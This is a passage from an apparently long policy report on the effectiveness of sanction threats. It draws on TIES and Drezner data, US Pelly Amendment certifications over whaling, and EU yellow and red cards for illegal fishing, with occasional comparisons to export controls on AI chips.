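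Under the widest definition, 262 of the 576 successes (45%) came before any sanction and 314 came afterwards. But Drezner's reading of the bargaining models implied that a large majority would come before any sanction, and in his own data 78% did.

Morgan and Kobayashi followed TIES threats through each stage. They used the 625 threats with enough information for their tests and counted only full or partial concessions as successes. Their figures can be set beside Drezner's if both start from the number of threats:

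| | US trade, labour and environmental disputes | TIES threats, 1945–2005 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Target conceded before a sanction | 90 (46%) | 134 (21%) |
| No concession and no sanction | 45 (23%) | 206 (33%) |
| Sender imposed a sanction | 60 (31%) | 285 (46%) |
| Target conceded after the sanction | 25 (42% of those sanctioned) | 93 (33% of those sanctioned) |

In the first column, "conceded" means a change that the target carried out. Targets that made only nominal concessions are among the failures.

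Early concessions were more than twice as common in Drezner's US disputes as in TIES. A lenient definition of success can't explain the difference, because Drezner's definition was in one respect stricter than the one used in TIES. The American officials in his cases were also no more willing to act, imposing sanctions after 57% of failed threats, compared with 58% for the senders in TIES. Counting negotiated settlements as successes narrows the gap only a little. Under the widest definition, 262 of the roughly 1,050 TIES cases with a public threat, or 25%, were early successes.

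The difference more likely comes from the kinds of threat counted. Every threat in Drezner's sample followed an official US procedure, and many concerned access to the American market. TIES also includes vague warnings, threats by weaker states and remarks by individual legislators, which a target could often safely ignore. If so, 46% is the better starting point for a formal certification backed by a large market, and 21% to 25% for an official's warning that sanctions are possible.

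In the TIES data, imposed sanctions succeeded more often than threats, at 33% against 21%. This is consistent with the theory of selection effects, because the sanctioned targets had a second chance to concede. Among threats that ended without a sanction, 39% succeeded. That is still higher than the rate for imposed sanctions, but the gap is much smaller than the one Drezner found. Overall, 36% of threats eventually produced a concession.

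### Why some threats work

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) used TIES to test three explanations for why threats work. A threat might succeed because the sanction would be expensive for the target, because the target knows how determined the sender is, or because backing down would hurt the sender's leaders politically at home. The main test covered 280 threats that ended without a sanction, counting negotiated settlements as successes and unfinished cases as failures.

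Only the expected cost to the target clearly predicted success. TIES coders used news reports to rate this cost as minor, major or severe, and each step up multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9. If a threat of minor losses had a one-in-three chance of working, an otherwise identical threat of major losses would have about a three-in-four chance. The result held when the researchers replaced the ratings with the share of the target's trade that was with the sender.

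The true effect of cost may be smaller than estimated. The 280 cases exclude threats that led to sanctions, so the test compares targets that conceded with targets that refused and were not sanctioned. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders were more likely to carry out a failed threat when the sanction would cost the target a lot. The sample would therefore omit many failed high-cost threats, making high-cost threats look more successful than they were.

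Other work still supports the cost explanation. Walentek and colleagues report that Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) found evidence for it. That study measured cost by the total trade between the two countries, which can mislead because few sanctions cut off all trade. European Union sanctions on Russia, for example, exempted natural gas, Russia's main export to the bloc. According to *Using the carrot as the stick*, an article on US foreign aid and sanction threats, Bapat and colleagues (2013) also found in the TIES data that threats of severe costs were far more effective.

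The expected cost to the target was minor in at least three-quarters of the TIES cases where it was rated. A developer that lost its supply of advanced chips might lose much more than a typical target in the data. The statistics suggest that a larger expected loss would strengthen the threat, but they include few comparable cases from which to estimate by how much.

To test the second explanation, Walentek and colleagues used alliances to measure how well two governments understood each other. A direct ally scored 1, an ally's ally 2, and so on. The score did not predict whether a threat would work, but threats did better than imposed sanctions between direct allies and worse between more distant states.

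One possible explanation is that allies can judge each other's resolve and settle early. The alliance score may instead reflect their greater opportunity to warn each other in private. Either explanation would favour American pressure on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over pressure on China, at least at the threat stage. But an alliance is a rough measure of how well one government knows another's intentions in a particular dispute.

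The third test used the sender's democracy score, on the assumption that elected leaders suffer more for making empty threats. This score did not predict success either. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions as the score rose, but this does not establish that democracies' threats succeed more often than autocracies' threats. The results were similar when the researchers instead measured freedom of expression or electoral competition.

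A sender's past behaviour mattered more. Walentek and colleagues averaged how committed the sender had appeared in its earlier disputes, on a scale from 1 to 3. One additional point doubled the odds that a new threat would work, which would raise a one-in-three chance to one in two. This gives some support to Kleinberg's advice that senders should consider their reputations, though coders had to judge commitment partly from what senders said and did in public.

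Among the 434 threats for which Morgan and Kobayashi had data on all their variables, those with clear demands also succeeded more often. They estimate that a threat with a 15% chance of success would have about a 42% chance if the sender said clearly what had to change. Senders may find it easier to be clear when they want something simple, so part of this difference could come from what they wanted. Even so, the result suggests that warnings like the one from BIS to countries that "tolerate evasion" are less likely to work, because they leave a government to guess how much enforcement would be enough.

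Morgan and Kobayashi expected threats to work better when the sender cared strongly about the issue, because it would be more willing to carry them out. They classed a dispute as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or the supply of weapons and materials to others. Threats in these disputes succeeded less often than threats in other disputes. Perhaps the targets cared just as much, which would cancel the sender's advantage. The finding is discouraging for threats over AI chips, which the United States treats as both a military and a commercial technology.

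Threats were also less effective when the sanction would be expensive for the sender, as bargaining theory predicts, but this result became too weak to rely on once the researchers controlled for trade, alliances and type of government.

The effect of cooperation among senders is harder to assess. Under the strict definition of success, 51% of multilateral efforts in the TIES data succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones, but these figures combine threats with imposed sanctions. When Walentek and colleagues looked only at threats, having several senders made no reliable difference in their main test, though it did in the version that measured cost by trade dependence. The number of senders also does not show whether they include the suppliers the target could otherwise turn to.

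### When firms adjust

Morgan and Kobayashi found little support for the bargaining model and suggest that researchers have misunderstood the cost of sanctions. If a government bans trade worth $3 million a year, the target's companies look for other suppliers, change their products or close. Most of the cost then comes during a short adjustment period, so the target does not necessarily lose $3 million every year. Lifting the ban later may not restore the old business.

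A target in this position has the strongest reason to concede before the sanction begins, because complying brings little relief once its companies have signed new contracts. It might still resist the threat if it expects weak enforcement, since its companies would then have little to adjust to. For example, a cloud company deciding whether to turn away a Chinese customer would have to consider how likely inspectors are to discover the arrangement, as well as the penalty.

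Morgan and Kobayashi offer this as a possible explanation for their results but did not test it directly. They cite an earlier finding by Krustev and Morgan that targets which give in to imposed sanctions tend to do so within months. One would expect this if most of the pressure came early, but it would also fit a target that had mistaken a serious threat for a bluff.

### What the records miss

About a quarter of TIES cases involve a sanction but no public threat. Morgan and Kobayashi think the sender probably made a private threat in some of these. If that threat had worked, the case would probably not be in the data. The data can therefore omit successful private threats while including cases where they failed, which makes threats look less effective than they are. Public sources also cover some countries better than others. Morgan and colleagues used researchers who knew a range of languages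 to find lesser-known disputes, but acknowledge that their searches may still have found American cases more easily.

Partial concessions, by contrast, raise the reported success rate, because TIES counts them as successes even under its strict definition. Paper compliance can also count if it satisfies the sender. Drezner's definition would exclude most paper compliance, although that definition depends on what outside observers could see.

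The cases are also less independent than the totals suggest, because TIES counts each target as a separate case. In the early 2000s the United States threatened many countries to make them sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. This campaign accounts for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005. A policy that threatened 70 host states over AI chips would have a similar weight in a future data set, even if all the threats depended on a single decision in Washington.

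Senders also choose whom to threaten. Elected leaders, for instance, may prefer weak targets because voters like success. To account for this, Morgan and Kobayashi first estimated who threatens whom, using about 847,000 yearly pairings of countries, nearly all of which involved no threat. Governments were more likely to make threats if they were rich, close to the other country or already in a military dispute with it. The results still did not support the bargaining model after this correction. But the method can correct only for what researchers measure, and the data do not include a sender's private knowledge that a target is about to give in.

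Gaps in the records reduce the samples further. TIES has a rating of the expected cost to the target in only 863 of its 1,412 cases, and cases missing other variables also drop out of the tests. The dropped cases are unlikely to be random, since journalists write more about large disputes.

Success rates from different data sets are also hard to compare because their units may differ. One version of EUSANCT, a more recent collection, has 15,231 entries arranged by sender, target and year, so a sanction that lasts ten years can fill ten entries, while the same dispute is one case in TIES. TIES stops in 2005 because its compilers found that information on later disputes was incomplete and that many of those disputes were unresolved. It therefore contains no threats over the chips that now train large AI models.

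None of these success rates subtracts the changes that would have happened without a threat, or adds the breaches that fear of sanctions prevented.

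## Certifying countries under the Pelly Amendment: whaling and wildlife trade

US officials have used the Pelly Amendment, a law of 1971, for half a century against countries that undermine conservation programmes. Its record can show how a formal threat develops from one dispute to the next, which success rates cannot. Officials first certify a country, and the president then decides whether to ban imports from it. Presidents have rarely ordered a ban, and the law requires them to tell Congress why when they don't.

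### How certification works

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for its members but cannot punish members that exceed them. A member can also exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time. Denmark, Germany and Norway had used the same kind of objection to escape a ban on catching Atlantic salmon on the high seas. Congress passed the Pelly Amendment mainly to stop the Danish salmon fleet, though it covered whales from the start. The Supreme Court described the procedure in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986).

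If the Secretary of Commerce finds that foreign nationals are fishing in a way that will "diminish the effectiveness" of an international fishery conservation programme, the Secretary must certify this to the president. The president may then ban some or all fish imports from their country, or do nothing. He must report to Congress within 60 days and give his reasons if he has not banned all the country's fish products. According to a history by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, Congress extended the law to endangered species in 1978. The Secretary of the Interior can now certify a country too, and the president can ban its wildlife products.

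Officials can certify a country that has broken no treaty. President Ford explained the first whaling case in *Message to the Congress Reporting on International Whaling Operations and Conservation Programs* (1975). The IWC had set a quota of 5,000 Antarctic minke whales for the 1973–74 season. Japan and the Soviet Union objected, announced that they would take 4,000 each, and together killed 7,713. Because they had objected, the quota did not legally bind them, but in Ford's view they had still undermined it.

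Ford imposed no ban. Both governments had voted for the next season's quotas and seemed more conciliatory. He also told Congress that Japan had sold the United States $235 million of fish products in 1973, 36% of its fishery exports, and that losing them would cut the American supply by about 11% and raise the price of the rest.

By 1978, five certifications over whaling had led to no sanctions, though each time the president obtained a promise of future compliance. Frustrated by the delays and leniency, Congress passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment in 1979. Foreign fleets needed an allocation, or permitted catch, to fish within 200 miles of the American coast. Under the new law, once the Secretary of Commerce certified a country over whaling, the Secretary of State had to cut its allocation by at least half, though the import ban remained optional. A country that had not corrected the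 problem within a year could receive no further allocation.

The new law left the words "diminish the effectiveness" undefined. Officials who wanted to avoid the automatic cut could therefore still decline to certify.

### The record since 1974

The table sets out the main cases, including one in which the United States threatened certification and then withheld it.

| Country and year | American complaint | Threat | What the United States imposed | What the target did |
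|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Soviet Union, 1974 | Minke catch about 50% over quota | Fish import ban | Nothing | Voted for the next season's quotas |
| Japan, 1984 (not certified) | Sperm whaling and objection to the whaling moratorium | Import ban and loss of fishing rights | A smaller fishing allocation during the talks | Agreed to end commercial whaling, and did so by 1988 |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | Minke catch above its share | Import ban and loss of fishing rights | Allocation halved | Had not complied when the president reported |
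| Norway, 1986 | Commercial whaling despite zero quotas | Import ban | Nothing | Announced a halt after the 1987 season, and a return in 1992 |
| Japan, 1988 | Antarctic research whaling | Import ban and loss of fishing rights | Refusal of all fishing rights, when Japan had none | Continued |
| Taiwan, 1994 | Trade in rhinoceros and tiger parts | Import ban | Import ban | Made significant progress within a year |
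| Japan, 1995 | Research whaling extended to the North Pacific | Import ban | No import ban | Continued |
| Canada, 1996 | Licences to hunt bowhead whales | Import ban | Diplomatic steps and a freeze on seal-import waivers | Said it would go on issuing licences |
| Japan, 2000 | Two more species added to research whaling | Import ban and loss of fishing rights | Exclusion from US waters | Continued, and planned two non-lethal studies |
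| Iceland, 2004 | Research whaling | Import ban | No import ban | Resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
| Iceland, 2011 and 2014 | Commercial whaling, then trade in whale meat | Import ban | Diplomatic steps | Paused fin whaling in 2011 for other reasons, and had resumed by 2014 |
| Mexico, 2023 | Illegal totoaba fishing that kills vaquita porpoises | Import ban | Nothing by July 2023 | Had already given the wildlife treaty body a plan |
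| China, 2023 | Trade in pangolin scales | Import restrictions after 31 December | Nothing by November 2023 | Had taken some steps, short of closing its market |

The only import ban in the table is the one against Taiwan. *Ending the Siege on America's Bears*, a law article that proposes similar sanctions to protect bears, treats the ban as a model. It reports that Taiwan was known as the main force behind the international wildlife trade, and that environmentalists recognised its progress a year after the embargo. This progress is evidence for the effect of an imposed sanction, but gives little indication of what the threat alone had achieved. Washington did not sanction China, although the wildlife treaty CITES had called for trade measures against both China and Taiwan.

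Up to 1986, the whaling countries mostly responded with promises, and Japan and Norway each agreed to a date for stopping. From 1988 on, so far as the record shows, none of the certified whaling countries in the table, including Japan, stopped because of a certification.

### Japan's bargain of 1984

The IWC set a zero quota for sperm whales in the western North Pacific in 1981. A year later it ordered a moratorium on all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected to both decisions, so neither bound it. But Japanese fishermen were catching about $500 million worth of fish a year in American waters, and certification would have cut their allocation there by at least half.

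*新資料から浮かび上がる日本の商業捕鯨撤退が決定した瞬間* (roughly, "The moment that decided Japan's withdrawal from commercial whaling"), by the Waseda University researcher Sanada, reconstructs the talks that followed. In September 1984 American negotiators offered a "life estate", under which Japan would phase out sperm whaling over the working lives of the current crews. The two sides broadly agreed on 20 years. At the next meeting, in October, the Americans cut this to two or three years, and the talks broke down.

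A whaling company that had been waiting for the result then sent out its boats, but they turned back under heavy pressure from Japanese fishermen who worked in American waters and feared the automatic cut. On 15 October Washington also announced Japan's last fishing allocation of the year, only a quarter of what it had apparently planned. Japan had therefore experienced part of the threatened sanction before being certified.

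In November the Americans offered two options. Japan could drop its objection on sperm whales alone and take a limited number of them for two seasons without certification, or it could drop all its objections and continue limited commercial whaling until 1987. Japan first chose the narrower option. By then two companies had begun hunting again and American conservation groups had sued to force a certification. Japan accepted the broader option after the Americans reworded it to look less like a commitment.

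The letters exchanged on 13 November allowed up to 400 sperm whales in each of the next two coastal seasons and 200 in each of the two after that. Japan would withdraw its sperm-whale objection by 13 December and its moratorium objection by 1 April 1985. Washington promised not to certify Japan for whaling within these terms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tokyo says Washington erred in announcing a whale pact* (1984) reported that Japan denied having agreed to stop all commercial whaling. Sanada thinks the text shows that Japan had in effect accepted this. The ambiguity probably made the concession easier for the Japanese government to defend at home.

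Both governments had reason to keep certification as a threat. Japanese negotiators had warned that certification during the talks would make concessions "totally impossible", according to a State Department memorandum, and American diplomats seem to have agreed. Certification would have triggered the fishing cut, removing much of Japan's reason to settle. Even Senator Bob Packwood, who had written the automatic sanction into law, supported the agreement. The State Department's *Night Note to President Reagan* records that he called it the best the United States could get.

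The 1984–85 whaling season gives unusually good evidence that the pressure changed behaviour. Japan had planned to take up to 3,027 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere and the Soviet Union up to 3,028, about the same as the year before. Washington told each to stop at 1,941, and the November agreement gave Japan no protection if it exceeded the minke quota. Japan kept to the limit and the Soviet Union did not, according to *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Whaling Activities* (Reagan, 1985).

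The United States then certified the Soviet Union and halved its fishing allocation. Reagan decided against an import ban because Moscow could easily sell its king crab and other products elsewhere. With a ban, the American side of a joint fishing venture could also have lost more than $12 million and 90,000 tonnes of catch. Japan and the Soviet Union faced the same quota under the same laws in the same season, but Japan had more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The two countries also differed in many other ways, including Japan's alliance with the United States, so the comparison can't show how much of Japan's restraint came from the fishing threat.

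### The secretary's discretion

The conservation groups' lawsuit threatened the American side of the bargain. A federal district court ordered the secretary to certify Japan at once. Japan then promised to withdraw its objection to the moratorium, but only if the United States got the order reversed. Associated Press' *Japan Pledges to End Whaling in 1988* (1985) reported that American officials in Japan said an end to Japanese whaling might well depend on the case. A divided appeals court later upheld the order.

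Japan's condition was a demand for assurance that conceding would protect its fishermen. If the courts could still force a certification afterwards, Japan would do better to maintain its objection and continue whaling.

The Supreme Court ruled for the secretary by five votes to four in 1986. The majority reasoned that Congress had not defined what it means to "diminish the effectiveness" of the whaling rules or required certification for every catch over quota, and that the IWC convention allowed Japan to object. It concluded that the secretary could reasonably decide that a firm end date for Japanese commercial whaling would do more for whales than a sanction that might fail. The majority also noted that Congress had not adopted Packwood's 1984 proposal for automatic certification.

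Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the secretary had never found Japan's past catches harmless. He thought the secretary had preferred a different penalty from the one Congress had prescribed. On all five earlier occasions, the secretary had certified the country involved even though it promised immediate compliance, whereas Japan would continue whaling for years without being certified. Marshall also doubted that Japan had promised to stop, since it had formally undertaken only to withdraw an objection.

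Events supported the majority's view of what Japan would do next. Japan ended its commercial whaling in the Antarctic in March 1987 and along its coasts in March 1988. Marshall's warning about discretion also proved reasonable. The ruling allowed officials to credibly promise a target relief, but every later target could also see from it that a catch over quota need not lead to certification.

### Research whaling

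The IWC convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for science. In July 1984, months before the bargain, an advisory panel to the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had recommended that Antarctic whaling continue as research. A research ship left for the Antarctic in December 1987 with a plan to take up to 300 minke whales.

The Secretary of Commerce certified Japan in February 1988, but acknowledged in his notice to the president, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Japan*, that Japan then had no fishing allocation to cut. Verity (1988), in *Letter From Secretary of Commerce Verity to President Reagan*, recommended the strongest available fishing sanction and advised keeping the import ban in reserve. Reagan (1988), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, accordingly refused Japan's requests for 3,000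 tonnes of sea snails and 5,000 tonnes of Pacific whiting, and barred it from future allocations. The Japanese law professor Sumi (1989) called the automatic sanction "purely symbolic" in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*.

Japan lost its allocation because the United States was reserving the fish in its waters for American boats, not because of whaling. By 1988 nothing remained for Japan. Hiroya Sano, who led the Fisheries Agency and attended the 1984 talks, later regretted the bargain. He suggested that Japan could have kept its objection, paid the whalers to stay in port, and resumed whaling once the Americans had nothing left to withhold. Sanada warns that this is hindsight, and Sano said he had lacked the power to do it. Still, the promise Japan accepted covered only certification, while the fishing rights it wanted to protect depended on a separate American policy.

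Further certifications followed when Japan extended its research whaling. The White House (1996) reported one over whaling in the North Pacific and an Antarctic whale sanctuary. According to *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Japanese Whaling Practices* (Clinton, 2000), the last of the three came after Japan added sperm whales and Bryde's whales to its North Pacific hunt. Clinton excluded Japan from American fishing waters, cancelled a fisheries meeting and raised the matter with the prime minister. He said he would consider restricting imports from firms that made whaling equipment, but thought import bans would not help at that time.

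Clinton questioned the programme's scientific value and noted that its whale meat was sold in Japan. Sumi had defended such sales as a way to fund a non-profit institute's research. Even if the programme was commercial whaling under another name, it took far fewer whales. Japan's Antarctic minke catch fell from about 3,000 in 1983–84 to 440 a year under the research programme by 2000, a drop of some 85%. On the four levels of response, Japan changed its conduct and much of the outcome, then partly reversed the change under a different legal heading. It left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling that July.

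### Iceland before and after 2004

Iceland first gave way without being certified. In the summer of 1986 it was killing whales under research permits and planned to sell almost all of the meat to Japan. The US Commerce Department warned that such sales would break international rules and could force the United States to restrict imports of Icelandic fish. The country was then Iceland's main customer for fish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Dispute Sours U.S.-Iceland Relations, Erodes Support for NATO Base*.

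Iceland suspended the hunt in July. The Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Angrily Halts Whaling, Blames U.S* (1986) quoted Prime Minister Steingrimur Hermannsson as saying that American threats had put the island's whole future in jeopardy. A day later, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that US officials were baffled and denied having threatened any trade sanctions. Either the officials were concealing a private threat or Iceland had inferred one from the law, and both would explain why Iceland gave in to a sanction that nobody had formally announced.

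The concession did political damage. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iceland to the Departments of State*, American diplomats reported that nothing since independence had inflamed Icelandic nationalism so strongly, apart from the "cod wars", Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain. The two governments then settled on smaller research hunts. In a letter reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, the Commerce Secretary promised not to certify Iceland for taking 80 fin and 20 sei whales in 1987, given its commitments for 1988. By October 1988, Iceland's foreign minister was saying that Washington fully supported a yearly hunt of 78 whales, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

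Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. It began a new research hunt in 2003, and the Commerce Secretary certified Iceland in 2004. When Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, his successor only kept the existing certification in force. According to Obama's (2011) *Message to the Congress Reporting on Pelly Certification and Icelandic Whaling*, Icelandic whalers took seven fin whales commercially between 1987 and 2007, then 125 in 2009 and 148 in 2010.

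In response to a new certification in 2011, Obama ordered diplomatic protests and reviews of cabinet visits and Arctic cooperation, but no trade measures. *Icelandic Whaling Activities*, an Icelandic rebuttal carried by Scoop, said that the hunts were sustainable and took only from abundant stocks. Another certification followed in 2014, this time over the trade in whale meat. In *Pelly Certification and Icelandic Whaling*, Obama (2014) again ordered protests and a review of cooperation, and asked officials to encourage whale watching as an alternative business.

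The United States certified Iceland in 2004 without imposing sanctions. This did not stop Iceland from resuming commercial whaling, and the United States then had no stronger formal finding to make. The lack of sanctions does not fully explain the resumption, because Iceland's 2002 reservation had already kept that option open.

### Why later certifications achieved less

The United States' loss of leverage over fishing best explains the change in Japan's case. In 1984, half of Japan's catch from American waters was worth about $250 million a year. By 1988, Reagan could refuse only small Japanese requests for whiting and sea snails. A government that reserved scarce chips for domestic buyers would similarly lose the ability to threaten foreign buyers with a cutoff.

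But fishing rights cannot explain the concessions of 1986. Norway had never fished in American waters, and Iceland's government cited its exports. Both could lose access to the American fish market, which the president could still close to them in 2004. If Iceland had found more buyers elsewhere by then, the same ban would have hurt less, as Reagan judged in the case of Soviet crab.

A more general explanation is that the United States repeatedly certified countries without imposing trade sanctions, and targets paid attention to that record. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Norway to the Department of State* records that in July 1985, Norway's whaling commissioner reminded an American diplomat that certification had affected the Soviet Union's fishing rights but not its fish exports. The commissioner also said that his prime minister did not bow to outside pressure when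 a principle was at stake.

Yet within a year Norway gave way. The Commerce Secretary certified Norway on 9 June 1986, and on 3 July Norway announced that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season. Reagan (1986), in *Message to the Congress on Norwegian Noncompliance With the International Whaling Commission*, withheld sanctions on the premise that Norway would not resume commercial whaling without the IWC's approval. The threat evidently still had some effect, despite a history of unimposed sanctions.

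The effect of withholding sanctions depends on the reason. When Ford and Reagan spared a country that had just made a promise, other targets could still believe that refusal would bring a ban. After 1988, presidents also spared countries that had refused. Senator John Kerry raised this problem with Clinton in February 1996, warning that anything short of sanctions on Japan would "signal a lack of commitment", as quoted in Animal People's *Clinton not expected to stand up to Japanese whalers* (1996). Japan enlarged its hunt four years later. Earlier, The Washington Post's *Norway, Iceland to Hunt Whales Again* (1992) had reported that Norway and Iceland would defy the moratorium, and Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Whaling Activities of Norway* (1992) had reported a new certification over Norwegian research permits.

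The president's duty to report to Congress may have weakened the threat of sanctions. Congress intended the duty to embarrass a president who did nothing, but his reasons were public, so a targeted country could learn from them how much an import ban would cost American consumers and fishermen.

Trade law gave targets another reason for doubt, because the Pelly Amendment allows import bans only as far as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) permits. Norway's commissioner questioned in 1985 whether a ban on its fish would be legal, and the US embassy in Oslo had been trying for some time to get an answer from Washington. *Environmental Trade Sanctions and the GATT* (Charnovitz, 1994) is devoted to the Pelly Amendment. DeSombre's *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* describes the wider quarrel between environmentalists who resent trade rules that forbid such bans and free traders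 who suspect that the bans are disguised protectionism. In 2000 Japan intended to appeal to the World Trade Organization if Clinton acted, according to the English-Speaking Union of Japan's *Keep U.S. domestic politics out of the whaling debate*.

In DeSombre's environmental cases, which Drezner used in his statistics, the United States carried out nearly all the threats that failed. Very few of those sanctions can have been Pelly import bans, so the figures do not contradict the record of restraint under the amendment or measure how believable a Pelly certification was.

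Domestic politics in the target countries made the loss of leverage worse. In 1984 Japan's whalers wanted to continue, but its trawler owners, who had much more to lose, wanted them to stop. The sanction had worked by giving one industry a stake in the other's conduct, much as Clayton and colleagues' model of threats to governments would predict. Once the trawlers had been shut out of American waters anyway, their owners had no reason to oppose research whaling.

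American pressure backfired in Iceland, where it united people against a larger ally. Canada had little to gain from yielding, because it did not expect a ban on its fish and could hardly give up an indigenous community's hunt to avoid one. It had left the IWC in 1982, and in 1996 two Inuit hunts each killed one bowhead whale under Canadian licences. *Message to the Congress on Canadian Whaling Activities* (Clinton, 1997) expressed support for aboriginal whaling managed through the IWC, but Canada had told Washington that it would neither rejoin nor stop issuing licences.

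The three explanations fit different countries. Japan lost its fishing rights and the lobby that depended on them at the same time, which is largely enough to explain its case. For Iceland, non-imposition probably mattered more, though there are too few cases to separate its effect from that of nationalism or a change in export markets.

### Markets and diplomacy

Japan and Norway might eventually have stopped whaling without a certification, so the threats may not have caused their concessions. By 1984 opponents of whaling held more than three-quarters of the votes in the IWC, enough to pass binding rules, and the Japanese advisory panel saw no realistic chance of winning support. Sanada adds that the foreign ministry and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone wanted to avoid a clash with Washington, while the Fisheries Agency wanted a soft landing. In Norway, some politicians had privately told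 American diplomats that the country would eventually phase out its whaling.

Iceland is the clearest case of a market effect. Its only fin-whaling company had suspended its hunt before Obama reported to Congress in 2011, because of the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, where it sold its meat. Someone who compared only the dates of certification and catch might have credited the American threat.

This argument is weaker for Japan in 1984. Diplomacy failed in October, when Washington shortened the phase-out, and succeeded in November, after the cut in fishing rights and when certification was close. The fishermen who forced the whaling boats back to port were worried about the sanction, and neither IWC votes nor demand for whale meat changed much in those four weeks. The general decline of whaling may explain why Japan was open to a settlement, but the threat better explains the settlement's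 date and terms.

Mexico's response is harder to credit to the Pelly Amendment. Campaigners petitioned for certification in 2014 because nets set for totoaba, a protected fish, were drowning the last vaquita porpoises. Certification took nine years and a federal lawsuit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, and by then fewer than ten vaquita remained, according to the Interior Department (2023). Mexico had submitted its enforcement plan in April 2023, a month before the American certification but after the CITES secretariat recommended a suspension of trade. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Notification Regarding Mexico's Enforcement Obligations*, Biden (2023) called the steps so far important but insufficient. He ordered at least quarterly meetings and a report within a year, on which any trade restrictions would depend.

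His threat to China later that year was more definite. Biden (2023), in *Message to the Congress on Notification Regarding China's Enforcement Obligations*, asked China to close its domestic market for pangolins, account openly for its stockpiles and remove pangolin parts from its list of approved medicines. If China had not made "significant commitments" by 31 December 2023, he planned to restrict certain Chinese imports. The message had a clear demand and a deadline, which most certifications lacked. But the deadline applied to commitments, so China could have met it by promising changes while its pharmacies still sold pangolin scales.

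## Formal warnings in fishing, wildlife, ozone and aviation rules

The European Union has carried out its threats over fishing more readily than American presidents did under the Pelly Amendment. It is the world's largest importer of fish, with 34% of the trade by value, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022). Since 2010, its rules have allowed the European Commission to warn a country that fails to control illegal fishing and, if it does not reform, to ban imports of its catch.

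### How the fishing cards work

Fish caught at sea can enter the EU only with a certificate from the country whose flag the boat flies, confirming that the catch was legal. The certificate is unreliable if that government doesn't know where its boats fish. The Commission therefore pressures governments, although private companies do most of the fishing.

The Commission starts with a questionnaire, a check of sample certificates and usually a visit. If it finds serious problems, it can offer training and advice. A country that still makes too little progress receives a "yellow card", a formal decision that gives the Commission's reasons but carries no sanction. The card comes with a plan of reforms, and the country has an initial six months to act.

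If the country reforms, the Commission lifts the warning, which amounts to a "green card". If it doesn't, the Commission can issue a "red card", and EU members must then refuse fish from that country's boats. The Council of member governments also puts the country on a list that bars European boats from its waters. Since January 2024, boats from listed countries have also lost access to European ports, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2024).

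By 2022 the Commission had given yellow cards to 27 countries. The European Court of Auditors found that it had lifted 14 of these warnings after one to four years and followed six others with red cards. Three of those six countries had since come off the list. Cameroon received a red card in January 2023, which brought the number of countries under a ban to four (Africanews, *Cameroonian fishery products banned in EU*, 2023). Senegal received a yellow card in May 2024 (Quentin, *Senegal handed EU yellow card*, 2024). The Commission has therefore warned at least 28 countries and given red cards to at least seven.

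On the 2022 figures, 52% of the warned countries satisfied the Commission without a ban, slightly more than the 46% of targets that conceded early in the American disputes Drezner studied. The 52% understates the effect of the whole procedure, because a yellow card usually goes to a government that has not reformed under milder pressure. The Commission has been in contact with more than 60 governments about illegal fishing, and the auditors found that most of those with serious problems made the necessary changes during informal talks, before any card was issued.

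More recent results are less encouraging. Popescu and Chahri (2017), in a tally later extended to August 2018, counted 11 lifted warnings, which had lasted between 10 and 43 months. But from the end of 2020 to its April 2024 report, the European Commission lifted only one yellow card and issued two red ones. It has also warned Panama and Ghana a second time, after finding that both had relaxed their efforts once they were cleared.

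| Country | Yellow card | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Belize | November 2012 | Red card November 2013, off the list December 2014 |
| Guinea | November 2012 | Red card November 2013, off the list October 2016 |
| Solomon Islands | December 2014 | Warning lifted February 2017 |
| Thailand | April 2015 | Warning lifted January 2019 |
| Comoros | 2015 | Red card 2017, still on the list January 2023 |
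| Vietnam | October 2017 | Warning still in force August 2026 |

### Thailand's four years under warning

Thailand processes much of the world's tuna and exports a lot of fish to Europe, so it had much to lose. In 2011 the Commission found that Thai officials were certifying catches without adequate controls. Informal talks followed but made too little progress, according to IUU Watch (2015), and the Commission issued a yellow card in April 2015.

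Thai boats had been fishing without valid licences, and port officials had no legal power to inspect foreign boats or turn them away. By the end of that year, Thailand had adopted a new fisheries ordinance that covered licences, satellite tracking, inspections of crews and catches, and heavy penalties. It joined an international agreement on port inspections in 2016 and introduced an electronic system for tracing catches in 2017. The Commission lifted the card on 8 January 2019, according to its *Ocean Euronews episode 2 illegal fishing* (2019).

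The timing is good evidence that the warning mattered, since four years of talks without one had produced little. Thailand also knew by then that the Commission was prepared to act, because Belize and Guinea had received red cards in 2013. But the Thai government also faced other pressure, especially over forced labour on fishing boats. The military had taken power in 2014 and could make law by decree, which helps explain the speed of the reform.

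The Commission kept extending Thailand's six-month deadline, to almost four years in total, while the country made progress. This preserved the threat without punishing a government that was complying. South Korea needed less time, and the Commission cleared it in April 2015 after it had closed loopholes and rewritten the law on its distant-water fleet (The Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016)).

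### Whether fishing changed

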